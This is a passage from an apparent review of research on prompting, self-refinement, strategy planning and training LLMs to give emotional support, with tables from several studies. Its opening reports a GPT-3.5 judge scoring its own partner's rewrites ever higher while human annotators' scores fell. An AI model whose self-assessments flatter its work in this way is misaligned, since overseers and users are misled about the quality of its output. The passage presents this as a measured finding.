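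The researchers started with 23 personal essays written for college applications. One copy of a model gave each essay written feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote it. Five rounds produced six versions of each essay, including the original. The researchers then recruited 23 annotators, all native English speakers with a humanities background. Three annotators scored each version using the same rubric as the model, and no annotator saw two versions from the same run.

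When GPT-3.5 played both roles, its judge scored the original essays about the same as the annotators did. The judge's scores then climbed and stayed high, while the annotators' scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Another GPT-3.5 judge, given one essay at a time without the earlier exchange, stayed close to the annotators' scores throughout. GPT-3.5 inflated scores only when it took part in the exchange, so a general bias in how it scores essays can't explain the inflation.

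The shared history seems to matter most. Pan and colleagues let each copy see either one or three earlier rounds. When both copies saw the same rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one copy saw more rounds than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each condition, a real gap could easily have gone undetected. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way, so the writer makes the essay worse and the judge rewards the change.

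The rubric covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. With GPT-3.5, grammar and punctuation was the only item on which the human scores kept rising along with the judge's. On the other items, the human scores stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell in later rounds. If supportive replies behave the same way, most of the benefit comes from the first rewrite and later rounds mainly improve grammar that was already adequate, which is a reason to refine a reply only once.

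This argument is tentative because the task was essay writing and the models date from 2023. The effect was weaker in GPT-4, whose judge still gave higher scores than the annotators in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose towards the end. Today's models are also far stronger. In the more recent test by Gu and colleagues, interns rated GPT-4o's refined support replies about as highly as its plain ones, so refinement did not obviously make replies worse in dialogue. That test didn't compare the model's assessment of its rewrites with the interns' ratings, so it can't show whether the two diverged.

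Developers can guard against the problem fairly easily by ignoring the scores from inside the loop and giving the finished reply to a judge without access to the earlier versions. In the essay experiment, that was enough to make GPT-3.5's scores agree with the annotators' again.

### Rewriting with and without guidance

The results of self-refinement also depend on what the feedback contains. In *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked clinical psychologists to judge rewrites made with and without expert guidance.

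Cognitive reappraisal means changing how you interpret a situation to change how you feel about it. Someone who blames themselves for a breakup may feel less guilty after considering that a relationship depends on both partners. Helping someone reappraise a situation is more ambitious and riskier than comforting them, which is why the ESConv framework leaves it out.

Psychologists on the team wrote a set of guiding principles, called RESORT, for six judgements that people make about their situation, including whether they caused it, whether they can control it and whether it deserves their attention. The principle on control is to tell the person whether they can control the situation, and to suggest facing it, getting help or taking a break. The model might then tell the bereaved user that nobody could have stopped the death, but that the brother might accept a different weekend.

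The researchers took posts from Reddit forums on anxiety, anger, parenting and Covid-19, and compared several ways of prompting three models to reply. The generic prompt asked the model to help the writer reappraise the situation. Plain self-refinement then repeatedly asked the model to revise its reply to do this better. With guidance, the model either got one of six principles in its first prompt or rewrote its reply for each of the six. In some versions, it also analysed how the writer saw the situation before replying.

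Four psychologists with master's or doctoral degrees scored the replies, with two scoring each reply. They gave up to 10 points for following the relevant principle and up to 5 for empathy.

| Method | GPT-4 Turbo: principle | GPT-4 Turbo: empathy | Llama 2 13B: principle | Llama 2 13B: empathy | Mistral 7B: principle | Mistral 7B: empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 3.88 | 3.31 | 6.25 | 3.88 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
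| Plain self-refinement | 2.69 | 2.56 | 4.31 | 2.88 | 4.14 | 2.64 |
| One principle, no rewriting | 7.31 | 3.81 | 7.81 | 3.75 | 6.50 | 3.43 |
| Six principles, rewriting for each | 7.81 | 3.88 | 7.81 | 4.12 | 7.43 | 3.71 |
| Analysis and six principles, rewriting for each | 8.31 | 4.25 | 6.44 | 3.25 | 5.71 | 3.14 |

Plain self-refinement scored lower than the generic prompt on both scales for all three models. However, the model never criticised its own draft. It was only given the same request every time, to revise the reply so that it helped the person reappraise better. The result is some evidence against rewriting without a critique, but little evidence against Madaan and colleagues' method, which uses specific feedback.

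The prompts may also explain some of the drop. All of them ended by asking for a brief reply, so each plain rewrite may have cut more of the sympathy. The psychologists gave low empathy scores to replies that were blunt or distant. The guided rewrites were partly protected because their prompt also told the model to change the previous version as little as possible.

The scores for following the principles favour the guided replies because the other methods never showed the model the principles, so empathy is the fairer comparison. For GPT-4 Turbo, putting one principle in the first prompt raised empathy by 0.50 points, and rewriting for all six added only 0.07. For Mistral, the same two steps added 0.57 and 0.28. For Llama, one principle lowered empathy slightly, and only rewriting raised it above the generic prompt's score. On two of the three models, most of the gain came from telling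 the model what a good reply should do, as it did when an instruction to listen restrained GPT-5's advice.

The published significance tests make the guided methods look better than this because they compare each one with plain self-refinement instead of the generic prompt. For example, Llama's rewrites with analysis and principles scored 6.44 on following the principles, compared with 4.31 for plain self-refinement, a highly significant difference. But the generic prompt scored 6.25, and its replies were more empathetic.

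These averages come from few replies. The psychologists rated 184 model replies, which works out at eight per method for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama and seven for Mistral. Their agreement with one another was moderate, at 0.453 for following the principles and 0.400 for empathy. GPT-4 also scored the replies, but its agreement with the psychologists was lower, at 0.211 for the principles and 0.310 for empathy.

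The psychologists found too little harm in the model replies to distinguish the methods. About 98.1% of their ratings of these replies indicated no harm, and they agreed well on this (0.824). A harm rate of 0.06 means that one psychologist objected to one reply. Plain self-refinement and the generic prompt each received one objection, both with Mistral. By contrast, the psychologists marked the top Reddit comments as harmful 38.6% of the time, often because a comment caused anxiety or dismissed professional help. Zhan and colleagues had removed offensive and harmful posts beforehand and chose everyday problems, so the low rates for model replies don't extend to a crisis. They recommend that a person check such replies before anyone receives them.

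Guidance can also lead a model to give the wrong kind of help. Under the principle on coping with problems, the model should have the person break the problem into steps, "like a to-do list", and enjoy crossing items off. The psychologists often gave replies low marks for adherence to the principles if they lacked practical steps. A reply that scores well might therefore give the bereaved user a schedule for clearing the flat. Someone who has asked for help with a task may want that, but a model that applies the principle to everyone will give advice to people who haven't asked for it.

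### Pointing to the faults in a draft

General principles don't identify what is wrong with a particular draft. *FINEST* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated general criteria from criticism of individual drafts. The researchers asked GPT-4o to improve 3,000 Korean replies to sensitive questions, rewriting each once.

FINEST is a list of ten error types in three categories. Content errors include bias against a social group and disregard for other opinions. Logic errors include missing steps, contradictions and repetition. Appropriateness errors include giving no clear answer and ignoring the context of the question.

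The first method gave GPT-4o only an instruction to improve the reply. The second added the list of error types. The other two also added GPT-4o's own evaluation of the reply, either as errors tied to particular sentences or as a score from 1 to 7 for each category with written reasons. To measure the effect, GPT-4o marked the sentences with errors before and after the rewrite.

| Change in the share of sentences with errors | Content | Logic | Appropriateness |
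|---|---|---|---|
| Told only to improve the reply | −9.62% | −8.65% | −21.26% |
| List of error types | −34.70% | −6.56% | −13.71% |
| List and marked errors | −38.15% | −12.35% | −24.19% |
| List and scores with reasons | −29.11% | −15.66% | −33.09% |

The paper's headline figure of 33.09% covers only appropriateness, where the share of faulty sentences fell from 0.53 to 0.36. Rewriting without guidance achieved almost two thirds of that reduction.

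The list of error types did far better than unguided rewriting on content but slightly worse on logic and appropriateness. A plausible reason is that the list supplies a requirement the model would otherwise miss, that a good answer has to respect several opinions. The list adds little on clarity and coherence, which are already familiar requirements, so the model needs feedback on where its draft falls short. Both methods that gave such feedback beat the list alone on logic and appropriateness. This supports Madaan and colleagues' advice to make feedback specific, which the plain baseline in Zhan and colleagues' study did not follow.

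GPT-4o found the errors, rewrote the replies and then counted the errors that remained, which is a reason for caution given the essay experiment. The feedback was also imperfect. The researchers considered 80.2% of a sample of 53 evaluations acceptable, so about one in five might have misdirected a rewrite.

Professional annotators also compared 150 original replies with the versions rewritten from scores and reasons, and preferred the rewrites in 88.0% of cases. Agreement among the annotators was fairly high, at 0.631. Their preferences agreed with GPT-4o's counts, at least on whether a rewrite was better than the original.

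The annotators never compared guided rewrites with unguided ones, so the 88.0% doesn't show that the feedback was necessary. It also isn't a pure test of self-refinement, because GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Orion-14B wrote the originals and the annotators may partly have preferred a newer model's writing. Half of the 3,000 originals came from prompts that told the model to agree or disagree with the question. Those replies were deliberately one-sided, so they had plenty of room to improve on a scale that penalises one-sidedness.

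The study's questions limit what it can show about emotional support, because they are "sensitive" mostly in the sense of being socially contentious, such as whether terminally ill people should have a right to euthanasia or whether Koreans have a negative view of homosexuality. Such topics can upset a reader, but the person asking hasn't necessarily disclosed anything painful. The criteria would be a poor fit for the bereaved user. A reply revised to respect every opinion might explain the brother's side, and one revised to answer clearly might tell the user what to do about the weekend.

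When the annotators preferred an original reply, it usually had fewer errors and higher scores, and Oh and colleagues concluded that forced revision can make a strong reply worse. This finding seems likely to carry over to current chatbots, which face a greater risk than a weak model because they already write supportive drafts. The full loop can avoid the problem because its stopping rule comes after the feedback and allows it to send the first draft unchanged, which a one-pass system that always rewrites cannot do. It may be best to criticise every draft but rewrite only those with a definite fault, and only once.

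### Rewrites as training data

Developers can avoid the delay that refinement causes by running it in advance and training the model on the results.

Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, applied self-refinement to three small models, including Llama 3 8B. They first trained each model on ESConv, which made its replies empathetic but repetitive, with many sentences starting "It sounds like…" or "I'm sorry to hear that…". Each model then drafted replies to a large set of synthetic support conversations. For each conversation, it summarised the user's profile and emotional state and used the summary to rewrite its draft.

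Each draft and its rewrite formed a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that teaches a model to prefer one text to another. If C is the conversation, y the draft and ỹ the rewrite, DPO minimises this quantity:

L = −log σ( β [ log( P(ỹ | C; θ) / P(ỹ | C; θ′) ) − log( P(y | C; θ) / P(y | C; θ′) ) ] )

θ is the model in training, and θ′ is a frozen copy of it from before the training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which Ye and colleagues set to 0.1, controls the strength of the effect. L falls when the model becomes more likely than the frozen copy to produce the rewrite and less likely to produce the draft. The researchers also added an ordinary training term that makes the rewrites more likely, to keep the process stable. They then trained the new model again on fresh drafts and rewrites that it had written. The finished model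 replies without refining a draft first.

Fifty undergraduates tested the Llama versions in live conversations of at least eight turns each and rated their satisfaction. The versions trained on rewrites scored higher than the version trained only on ESConv, most clearly on how engaging, helpful and informative they were. Four graduate students held longer conversations in which two versions answered every message and the student picked the better reply. They also chose the versions trained on rewrites more often.

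Only one of the two overlap metrics reflected this improvement. BLEU-2 rose from 18.38 for the ESConv-trained Llama to 20.06 for the final version, but ROUGE-L fell from 16.72 to 15.50, and the same split appeared with the other two models. A developer who relied on ROUGE-L would have rejected the version that people preferred.

Live conversation is a much better test than reading single replies, but Ye and colleagues didn't report agreement between raters, because they considered it impractical to calculate with so many participants. The raters also compared the new versions only with the ESConv-trained one, not with plain Llama or a version that refined its replies on the spot, so it's unclear how much of the benefit of refinement remains after the training.

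It is also unclear whether the rewrites have to come from the model itself. In a separate experiment, the researchers started from plain Llama and took the preferred replies from people, GPT-4o or Llama's own rewrites.

| Source of the preferred replies | BLEU-2 after one round | BLEU-2 after two | ROUGE-L after one round | ROUGE-L after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.93 | 16.99 | 15.77 | 15.89 |
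| GPT-4o | 16.37 | 17.40 | 16.26 | 13.73 |
| The model's own rewrites | 15.22 | 16.69 | 12.37 | 12.99 |

Plain Llama started at 11.29 on BLEU-2 and 10.43 on ROUGE-L, so all three sources helped. Ye and colleagues argue that a model's own rewrites have an advantage because the model can keep producing new ones, while human and GPT-4o replies stay fixed. The figures support this only partly. On BLEU-2, the human replies gained more in the second round than the rewrites did and finished slightly ahead. The wording also became less varied in the second round of training on rewrites. Distinct-2, a measure of how many word pairs are different, fell from 95.67 to 82.96. The clearest advantage of rewrites is that they cost very little. Nobody rated the replies in this experiment, so it can't show which source people would prefer.

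A developer can also have a large model write the rewrites for a smaller one, for instance a model that has to run on a phone. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models*, did this with 2,000 situations from EmpatheticDialogues. GPT-4o improved replies to each situation, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the originals and the improved versions. (This team is separate from the one that studied spoken dialogue.)

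The study compared several instructions for GPT-4o's rewrite. The simplest was to make the reply more empathetic. Others were to improve one kind of empathy: cognitive (understanding the person's thoughts), affective (sharing their feelings) or compassionate (being moved to help). The remaining instructions were to improve all three at once, to improve them one after another in three rewrites, or to find the kind the draft lacked most and improve that. A judge then compared the trained model's replies with the untrained model's. These are the results for Llama when GPT-4o had also written the original replies.

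| Instruction for the rewrite | Wins, judged by GPT-4o | Wins, judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| More empathetic | 73.6% | 96.8% |
| Cognitive only | 80.8% | 97.6% |
| Affective only | 85.2% | 98.8% |
| Compassionate only | 81.6% | 96.8% |
| All three at once | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| All three in sequence | 70.8% | 96.4% |
| The kind most lacking | 89.6% | 99.2% |

Replies rewritten three times, once for each kind of empathy, did worst with both judges, even though the model received the same definitions as when it improved all three kinds at once. The same held for Mistral. Each rewrite may have undone some of the previous one. This fits the essay experiment, in which people saw little benefit after the first rewrite, but here the evidence comes entirely from language models.

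The win rates are hard to interpret. Gemini gave the trained Llama at least 96% of the wins under every instruction, so its scores barely distinguish between the instructions. The untrained models were also easy to beat: GPT-4o had already won more than 96% of comparisons with them. Many of the situations are also mild, such as a bag ripping and someone's tacos falling on the ground.

When GPT-4o wrote both the draft and the rewrite, nobody checked that the rewrite was better. The researchers had human empathy scores for the original human replies, but not for GPT-4o's drafts or rewrites. The preference training treated every rewrite as the better reply, so if GPT-4o made some replies worse in a way it couldn't recognise, as GPT-3.5 did with the essays, the small model learned to write the worse version. Xie and colleagues call human evaluation essential before anyone uses the method in practice.

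## Staged prompting and separate choice of a support strategy

In staged prompting, the system chooses what a reply should do before writing it. For example, it can decide in advance not to make suggestions, whereas a self-refining model has to find the unwanted suggestions in its draft and remove them.

### Exploration, comforting and action

Most of these systems follow the ESConv framework, which moves from exploration to comforting to action. Questions and restatements belong mainly to exploration, while suggestions and information belong mainly to action.

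Human supporters, whom Liu and colleagues taught to adapt the order of the three stages, do mix them. In *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) sorted messages from ESConv by stage. Suggestions already made up 8.4% of the supporters' strategies in the exploration stage, compared with 24.4% in the action stage. Questions still made up 7.0% in action, down from 24.8% in exploration. *FiSMiness* (2025), which proposes another emotional support system, nevertheless describes the stages as sequential.

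If C is the conversation, I is background information about the user, S is the strategy and R is the reply, a pipeline draws them in this order:

S from P(S | I, C; θ′), then R from P(R | I, C, S; θ)

The strategy model θ′ can be the same as the writing model θ or a separate planner trained for the job. *ESCA* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a plug-in planner, while *MultiAgentESC* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several cooperating model instances. Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought also makes the model name a strategy, but inside the reply and in a single call.

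### Measuring which strategies a model prefers

Language models are poor at predicting which support strategy a human supporter would use next. Kang and colleagues had three models name one of the eight strategies before replying at 4,833 points in ESConv conversations. GPT-4 chose the same strategy as the human supporter 22.1% of the time, GPT-3.5 20.5% and Llama 2 70B 17.5%. Random choice would have matched 12.6% of the time.

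The models relied heavily on reassurance. GPT-4 chose "affirmation and reassurance" 60.0% of the time, compared with 17.9% for the human supporters. It chose to ask a question only 1.4% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the humans. A model that chose this way would tell the bereaved user that they are strong and will get through this, and would rarely ask about the door.

Kang and colleagues used the macro F1 score to measure how well models chose strategies. Each strategy's F1 score combines how often the model is right when it picks that strategy and the share of human uses of that strategy that it identifies. The macro score averages the eight F1 scores with equal weight, so a model can't score well just by picking the most common strategy.

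They measured favouritism with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players from the results of matches. Whenever the model picks strategy i where the human picked j, i wins a match against j. Each strategy gets a strength p, and the probability that i beats j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). The strengths are scaled to average 1, and preference bias is their standard deviation:

B = √( Σ (p_i − 1)² / N )

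Suppose there are only two strategies. A model reassures 30 times when the human asked a question, and asks a question 10 times when the human reassured. The model chose reassurance in 30 of these 40 disagreements, so reassurance has a strength of 1.5 and questions have a strength of 0.5. The bias is the standard deviation of these strengths, √((0.5² + 0.5²) / 2) = 0.5. A model that favoured neither strategy would have a bias of 0.

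With all eight strategies, GPT-3.5 had a strength of 4.49 for reassurance, 1.48 for reflecting feelings and 0.12 for questions, with the other five between 0.14 and 0.61. The squared differences from 1 add up to 15.28, and reassurance accounts for 12.18 of that. The bias is the square root of the average squared difference, which is 1.38.

A model with low bias can still choose strategies badly. If it picked them at random, but in the same proportions as the human supporters, its bias would be about 0.

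### Help from the model itself and from outside

Kang and colleagues then tried six ways to improve GPT-3.5's choices. Three used only GPT-3.5 itself: rewriting the reply on request, self-refinement with written feedback, and an emotional chain-of-thought that described the user's state before choosing a strategy. The other three used outside data or another model. One added inferences from COMET, a model trained on commonsense knowledge about what people want and how they react. Another put four randomly chosen example conversations in the prompt. In the last, a Llama 2 7B model trained on ESConv chose the strategy, and GPT-3.5 wrote the reply.

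Three annotators also compared some of the replies with those from plain GPT-3.5. They judged whether the person would accept the reply, whether it would help and whether it took account of the person's state. The percentages below are averages across these three criteria, and the remaining verdicts were ties.

| Method on GPT-3.5 | Strategy F1 | Preference bias | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L | Preferred to plain | Plain preferred |
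|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.50 | 1.38 | 6.27 | 14.86 | – | – |
| Rewriting on request | 13.40 | 1.60 | 5.68 | 14.50 | – | – |
| Self-refinement | 12.37 | 1.53 | 5.16 | 14.33 | 50.5% | 24.5% |
| Emotional chain-of-thought | 9.55 | 1.56 | 5.23 | 14.12 | – | – |
| Commonsense knowledge | 12.78 | 0.95 | 6.71 | 15.07 | 52.1% | 20.5% |
| Four examples | 16.91 | 0.82 | 7.45 | 15.22 | 57.2% | 18.2% |
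| Trained planner | 21.09 | 0.36 | 6.96 | 14.91 | 61.1% | 25.0% |

All three methods that used no outside help made the choice of support strategy worse and strengthened the bias toward certain strategies. As GPT-3.5 repeatedly refined its replies, it used the strategies it had favoured at the start more often and the neglected ones less often. Kang and colleagues conclude that a model can't correct this bias by itself.

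The human ratings don't fully support that conclusion. Annotators preferred self-refined replies to plain ones by about two to one, even though self-refinement lowered F1 and both overlap metrics and raised the bias. The paper reports that refinement significantly increased the share of poor replies, those scoring below 3 out of 5 for satisfaction. This share rose from 16.7% to 21.2% when the model rewrote on request, but only to 17.4% with self-refinement. Nobody rated the emotional chain-of-thought replies, so we don't know whether people would have liked those too.

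The planner improved both the automatic scores and the human ratings, and it cut the share of poor replies to 8.0%. Part of its lead on strategy scores comes from Kang and colleagues training it on ESConv, with equal numbers of each strategy, and then testing it against the choices of ESConv supporters. It is also unclear whether the planner beats putting four examples in the prompt, since that method lost fewer comparisons. Every percentage in the planner's detailed results is a multiple of 1/24, so its human comparison may have used far fewer than the 100 dialogues the researchers sampled.

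A planner doesn't have to be a large model. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, reached an F1 of 21.01 when trained for the same job, although its bias was higher at 0.60. Adding examples is easier than training a planner, but beyond about eight examples the bias grew again because GPT-3.5 began to overuse the category "others".

### How much the right strategy matters

In a separate test, Kang and colleagues varied only the strategy the model had to follow, and people rated satisfaction with the replies from 1 to 5.

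| Strategy given to the model | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.94 | 3.80 |
| Chosen at random | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| Chosen by the model | 4.00 | 3.89 |
| The human supporter's | 4.06 | 4.02 |

A random strategy lowered GPT-3.5's score by only 0.02 points, and Llama 2 scored slightly higher with a random strategy than with none. Even the strategy the human supporter chose raised GPT-3.5's score by only 0.12 points. It raised ROUGE-L more noticeably, from 15.25 to 17.16, but the reference reply follows that same strategy, so we would expect the two replies to share more words.

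The right strategy may matter more for avoiding bad replies. In the test that counted poor replies (those scoring below 3), giving GPT-3.5 the human's strategy cut their share from 16.7% to 3.8%, but didn't eliminate them.

A strategy that differs from one supporter's choice isn't necessarily a mistake, either. Madani and Srihari (2025) argue in *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations* that there is often no single correct way to continue. Reflecting the bereaved user's feelings and asking about the door could both work, but F1 would count one as wrong.

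This is also a problem for the leading explanation of preference bias. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, trace it to gaps in what a model learned before any training in emotional support. They sampled up to ten replies to each conversation, with a different example in the prompt each time. They called a case "highly known" if every reply used the human's strategy, "weakly known" if only some did, and "unknown" if none did. They suggest that a model falls back on familiar strategies when it lacks knowledge.

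The main evidence comes from training Qwen 2.5 7B on only the weakly known cases. Its bias was 1.22, compared with 1.79 after training on the full dataset, but its F1 was also lower, at 20.91 against 22.10. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a smaller and different set of examples could change the bias for other reasons. Also, an "unknown" case may be one where the model repeatedly chose another strategy that would have worked.

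Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward consistent choices in the known and weakly known cases and varied choices in the unknown ones. Bias fell to 1.12 and F1 rose to 26.16. Three annotators preferred the resulting replies in 41.3% of comparisons and those from ordinary reinforcement learning in 24.7%. The annotators did not compare the resulting replies with those from a plain or prompted model.

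The same study weakens the claim that self-refinement deepens the bias. On ESConv, self-refinement cut Qwen's bias from 2.22 to 1.16 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 2.34 to 1.36, and F1 rose for both. This effect is in the opposite direction from the earlier finding, though Zhou and colleagues call it "slightly different". Both models started with a much stronger bias than GPT-3.5, which may have left more room for improvement. On a second dataset, self-refinement barely changed the bias.

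### Inferring the emotion before replying

A pipeline can also assess the user and then reply, without choosing a strategy in between. Qian, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation*, tested this two-stage method on ChatGPT with conversations from EmpatheticDialogues. They first told the model not to rush to reply, and to infer the user's emotion and the situation behind it. They then told it to respond using those inferences and the conversation.

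Three annotators compared two-stage and plain replies to 100 conversations. They judged the two-stage reply more empathetic in 59.3% of comparisons and less empathetic in 17.3%. They also preferred it for coherence (48.0% to 16.0%) and informativeness (64.7% to 12.7%). Yet BLEU-2 fell from 6.19 to 4.99, and the replies became slightly less varied. Qian and colleagues point out that extra thought can make a reply less similar to the reference reply even when people like the result.

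In their example, a man was sad that the girl of his dreams seemed to like someone else, and planned to talk to her when she returned from abroad. Plain ChatGPT replied that this was a good plan and that it hoped everything would work out. The two-stage reply acknowledged his sadness, mentioned how difficult it was that she was away, and asked how he might approach the conversation. It was also twice as long, at 48 words against 24, which may have helped it look more informative.

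The first stage named the labelled emotion only 39.2% of the time. There were 32 labels, some as close in meaning as "sad" and "devastated", so many of the misses were probably close. When the researchers supplied the correct emotion, BLEU-2 recovered to 5.49, still below the score for the plain replies. They collected no human ratings of these replies, so we can't tell whether the wrong labels had made the replies noticeably worse for a reader.

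### Five agents or a single call

*Consensus-Driven Multi-Agent Cognitive Reasoning* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the assessment much further. Its system, MACRo, calls the same model in five different roles, or agents. The agents in turn describe the situation, a clue that sets off the person's reaction, the person's thought, their likely action and their emotion. A coordinator checks each part and can send it back for revision. Another procedure selects candidate parts that follow logically from the one before. The model then replies with the whole chain in its prompt.

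Most of the evidence comes from EmoBench, a set of 400 multiple-choice questions about understanding emotions and applying that understanding. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. On the English questions about understanding, Baichuan2-53B rose from 34.88% to 47.62%, but the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 rose only from 57.50% to 58.62%. The small Baichuan2-Chat-7B fell from 22.38% to 14.62%.

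The separate agents seem to contribute something. When Tu and colleagues removed the specialised roles, DeepSeek-V3's score dropped to 55.88%, lower than with no chain. At least on these questions, dividing the work between agents mattered more than the list of steps. However, the model was picking answers from a list, which is very different from writing a condolence.

The only test on replies used BlenderBot, an older and much weaker chatbot, which the researchers trained on ESConv with and without the chains. Two expert annotators rated replies to 30 dialogues on a three-point scale. The chains raised comforting from 2.10 to 2.55 and the quality of suggestions from 1.35 to 2.10. The automatic scores, BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L, also rose. But the result is a poor guide to what prompting would do for a current chatbot, because the test relied on training and started with a weak model.

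A system with this many calls is also slow. Hotta, Le and colleagues (2025) warn in *Metamo* that multi-step prompting can delay a reply beyond the five seconds that people perceive as natural. Metamo, their coaching system for everyday worries at work, therefore puts three steps into one prompt. The model looks for a distorted pattern of thinking, such as overgeneralisation, names the emotions in the conversation, and then writes an empathetic reply with a question that invites reflection.

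With GPT-4o mini, Metamo took 1.8 seconds to write the reply, compared with 2.4 for a plain prompt and 9.1 for InsideOut, a multi-agent system. Metamo's figure seems to leave out the analysis, which took another second, but the total would still be under three seconds. The reply step cost about four times as much as the plain prompt.

Metamo improved on the plain prompt in several kinds of test. On EmpatheticDialogues, it raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy in naming emotions from 42.87% to 48.48% and its BLEU-2 score from 2.13 to 3.97, though ROUGE-2 fell slightly. When five annotators rated 100 samples from 1 to 10, the empathy score rose from 8.04 to 9.12. With o3-mini, a model trained to reason, accuracy in naming emotions didn't improve (48.49% against 48.29%), but the annotators' empathy score still rose from 7.40 to 8.09. Such a prompt can therefore help even when it doesn't make the model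 better at naming emotions.

Hotta and colleagues also had 38 people try three versions of the coach and rate them from 1 to 5. Average satisfaction was 3.82 with a minimal ChatGPT prompt, 4.57 with a five-step coaching prompt and 4.79 with the full system. Reply quality scored 3.73, 4.24 and 4.33. Most of the improvement came with the coaching prompt, before the analysis of distorted thinking was added. The full version also had an avatar whose face changed with the user's emotion, which could account for some of the remaining gain. The chats lasted about six minutes and covered career changes, learning English and conflict with a teammate, rather than a loss such as the recent death of a mother.

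### Several strategies in one reply

A pipeline that picks one strategy for each turn is simpler than human conversation. In ESConv, 17.7% of supporters' turns combine two or more strategies, according to *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026). For example, a supporter might tell the bereaved user about a loss of their own, reassure the user and then ask a question.

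Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways to write replies that can use several support strategies. In All-in-One, the model writes every strategy and its text in a single pass. In One-by-One, it writes one strategy and its text, then decides whether to continue. If so, it runs again with what it has written so far, up to three times. The researchers also trained versions that first reason about the person's situation, thoughts and emotions and plan the support, then improved those versions with reinforcement learning.

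They measured how often the model matched the human supporter's exact sequence of strategies. They also held conversations in which GPT-5 played the person seeking help and, after each turn, judged how far that person's distress had eased. A conversation counted as successful if this improvement passed a set threshold within ten turns.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Exact match of strategies | BLEU-2 | Success, judged by GPT-5 |
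|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy per turn | 25.21% | 6.98 | 13.85% |
| All-in-One | 23.61% | 7.19 | 17.69% |
| All-in-One, reasoning | 29.72% | 8.39 | 32.31% |
| All-in-One, reasoning and reinforcement learning | 29.97% | 8.62 | 34.62% |
| One-by-One | 24.99% | 7.49 | 16.15% |
| One-by-One, reasoning | 29.55% | 8.28 | 26.15% |
| One-by-One, reasoning and reinforcement learning | 33.53% | 8.14 | 40.00% |

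Reasoning made a much larger difference than allowing several strategies in one reply. Even the final models used more than one strategy in only about 8% of their replies, so combining strategies can't explain most of the gain.

Three professional annotators then ranked conversations from the two final models and the one-strategy model, with 1 as the best. GPT-5 had favoured One-by-One, but the annotators put All-in-One first, with an average overall rank of 1.66, against 2.00 for One-by-One and 2.34 for the one-strategy model. All-in-One led most clearly on suggestions, while the two final models were almost level on identifying the problem. GPT-5's preference was fairly weak evidence, since it counted seven more successes for One-by-One in 130 conversations.

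The human rankings don't isolate the benefit of using several strategies, because the one-strategy model also lacked reasoning and reinforcement learning. No one ranked the versions with and without reasoning against each other. The researchers also prompted GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B to use one strategy at a time, and GPT-5 judged that none of them ever reached the threshold. People didn't rate those conversations, so their scores of zero may reflect the test more than the quality of the support.

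### Early errors and fixed orders

Later stages in a pipeline build on the output of earlier ones. Suppose the assessment is right 90% of the time, the chosen strategy suits a correct assessment 90% of the time, and the reply carries out the strategy 90% of the time. If no stage corrects another, all three go right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of cases.

For example, the first call might summarise the bereaved user's message as "a dispute with a brother about a flat". The second would then reasonably choose to provide suggestions, and the third would write a good plan for the weekend, but neither would address the grief because the summary left it out. This risk is greatest if the later calls see only the summary. In Qian and colleagues' second stage, and in the pipeline with Kang and colleagues' planner, the writing model also sees the conversation, so its reply can still address what the earlier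 stage missed.

The experiments suggest that a capable model often recovers from a mistaken label. GPT-3.5's ratings barely fell when the strategies were random, and annotators liked two-stage replies even though most of the emotion labels were wrong. A model may also not follow an instruction that doesn't suit the conversation. Kang and colleagues describe a case where the planner chose "information" and GPT-3.5 wrote something else.

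A model's freedom to depart from a planned strategy is a weakness when the strategy is right. Madani and Srihari found that, as conversations grew longer, Llama 2 chat models drifted towards general replies whatever strategy the prompt specified. They measured how much attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier word as it writes) went to the words describing the strategy. Replies followed the strategy more closely when the prompt kept more attention on those words.

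None of these studies tested the most serious error, an assessment that misses a sign of danger. If the first call records "no sign of suicidal thoughts" after the user writes "I just want to be with her", the next call may choose reassurance, and the system won't switch to a crisis procedure. A developer can reduce this risk by running a separate safety check on the user's own words instead of the first call's summary.

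A fixed order of stages can fail even when every assessment is correct. If the bereaved user writes, "My brother is ringing in ten minutes, what do I say?", they need a sentence they can use, but a system that must explore first will ask how they feel about the call. The reverse can happen ten turns later, once the system has moved on to action. The user mentions finding their mother's coat behind the door, and the system replies with another step in the plan. Many models already gave advice too readily without a pipeline that pushes them towards action.

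*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) similarly criticizes prompted systems for giving a model little guidance on how to change its strategy during a conversation. A pipeline can reduce this problem by reassessing the user on every turn and allowing any strategy at any time, including a return to comforting, but this requires extra model calls for every message.

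## What automatic metrics and LLM judges measure

Qian and colleagues' two-stage replies scored lower on BLEU-2 than plain ones, but annotators found them more empathetic. Both results can hold because BLEU-2 measures how closely a reply's words and word pairs match a reference reply, and an empathetic reply can be worded differently from the reference.

### The formulas

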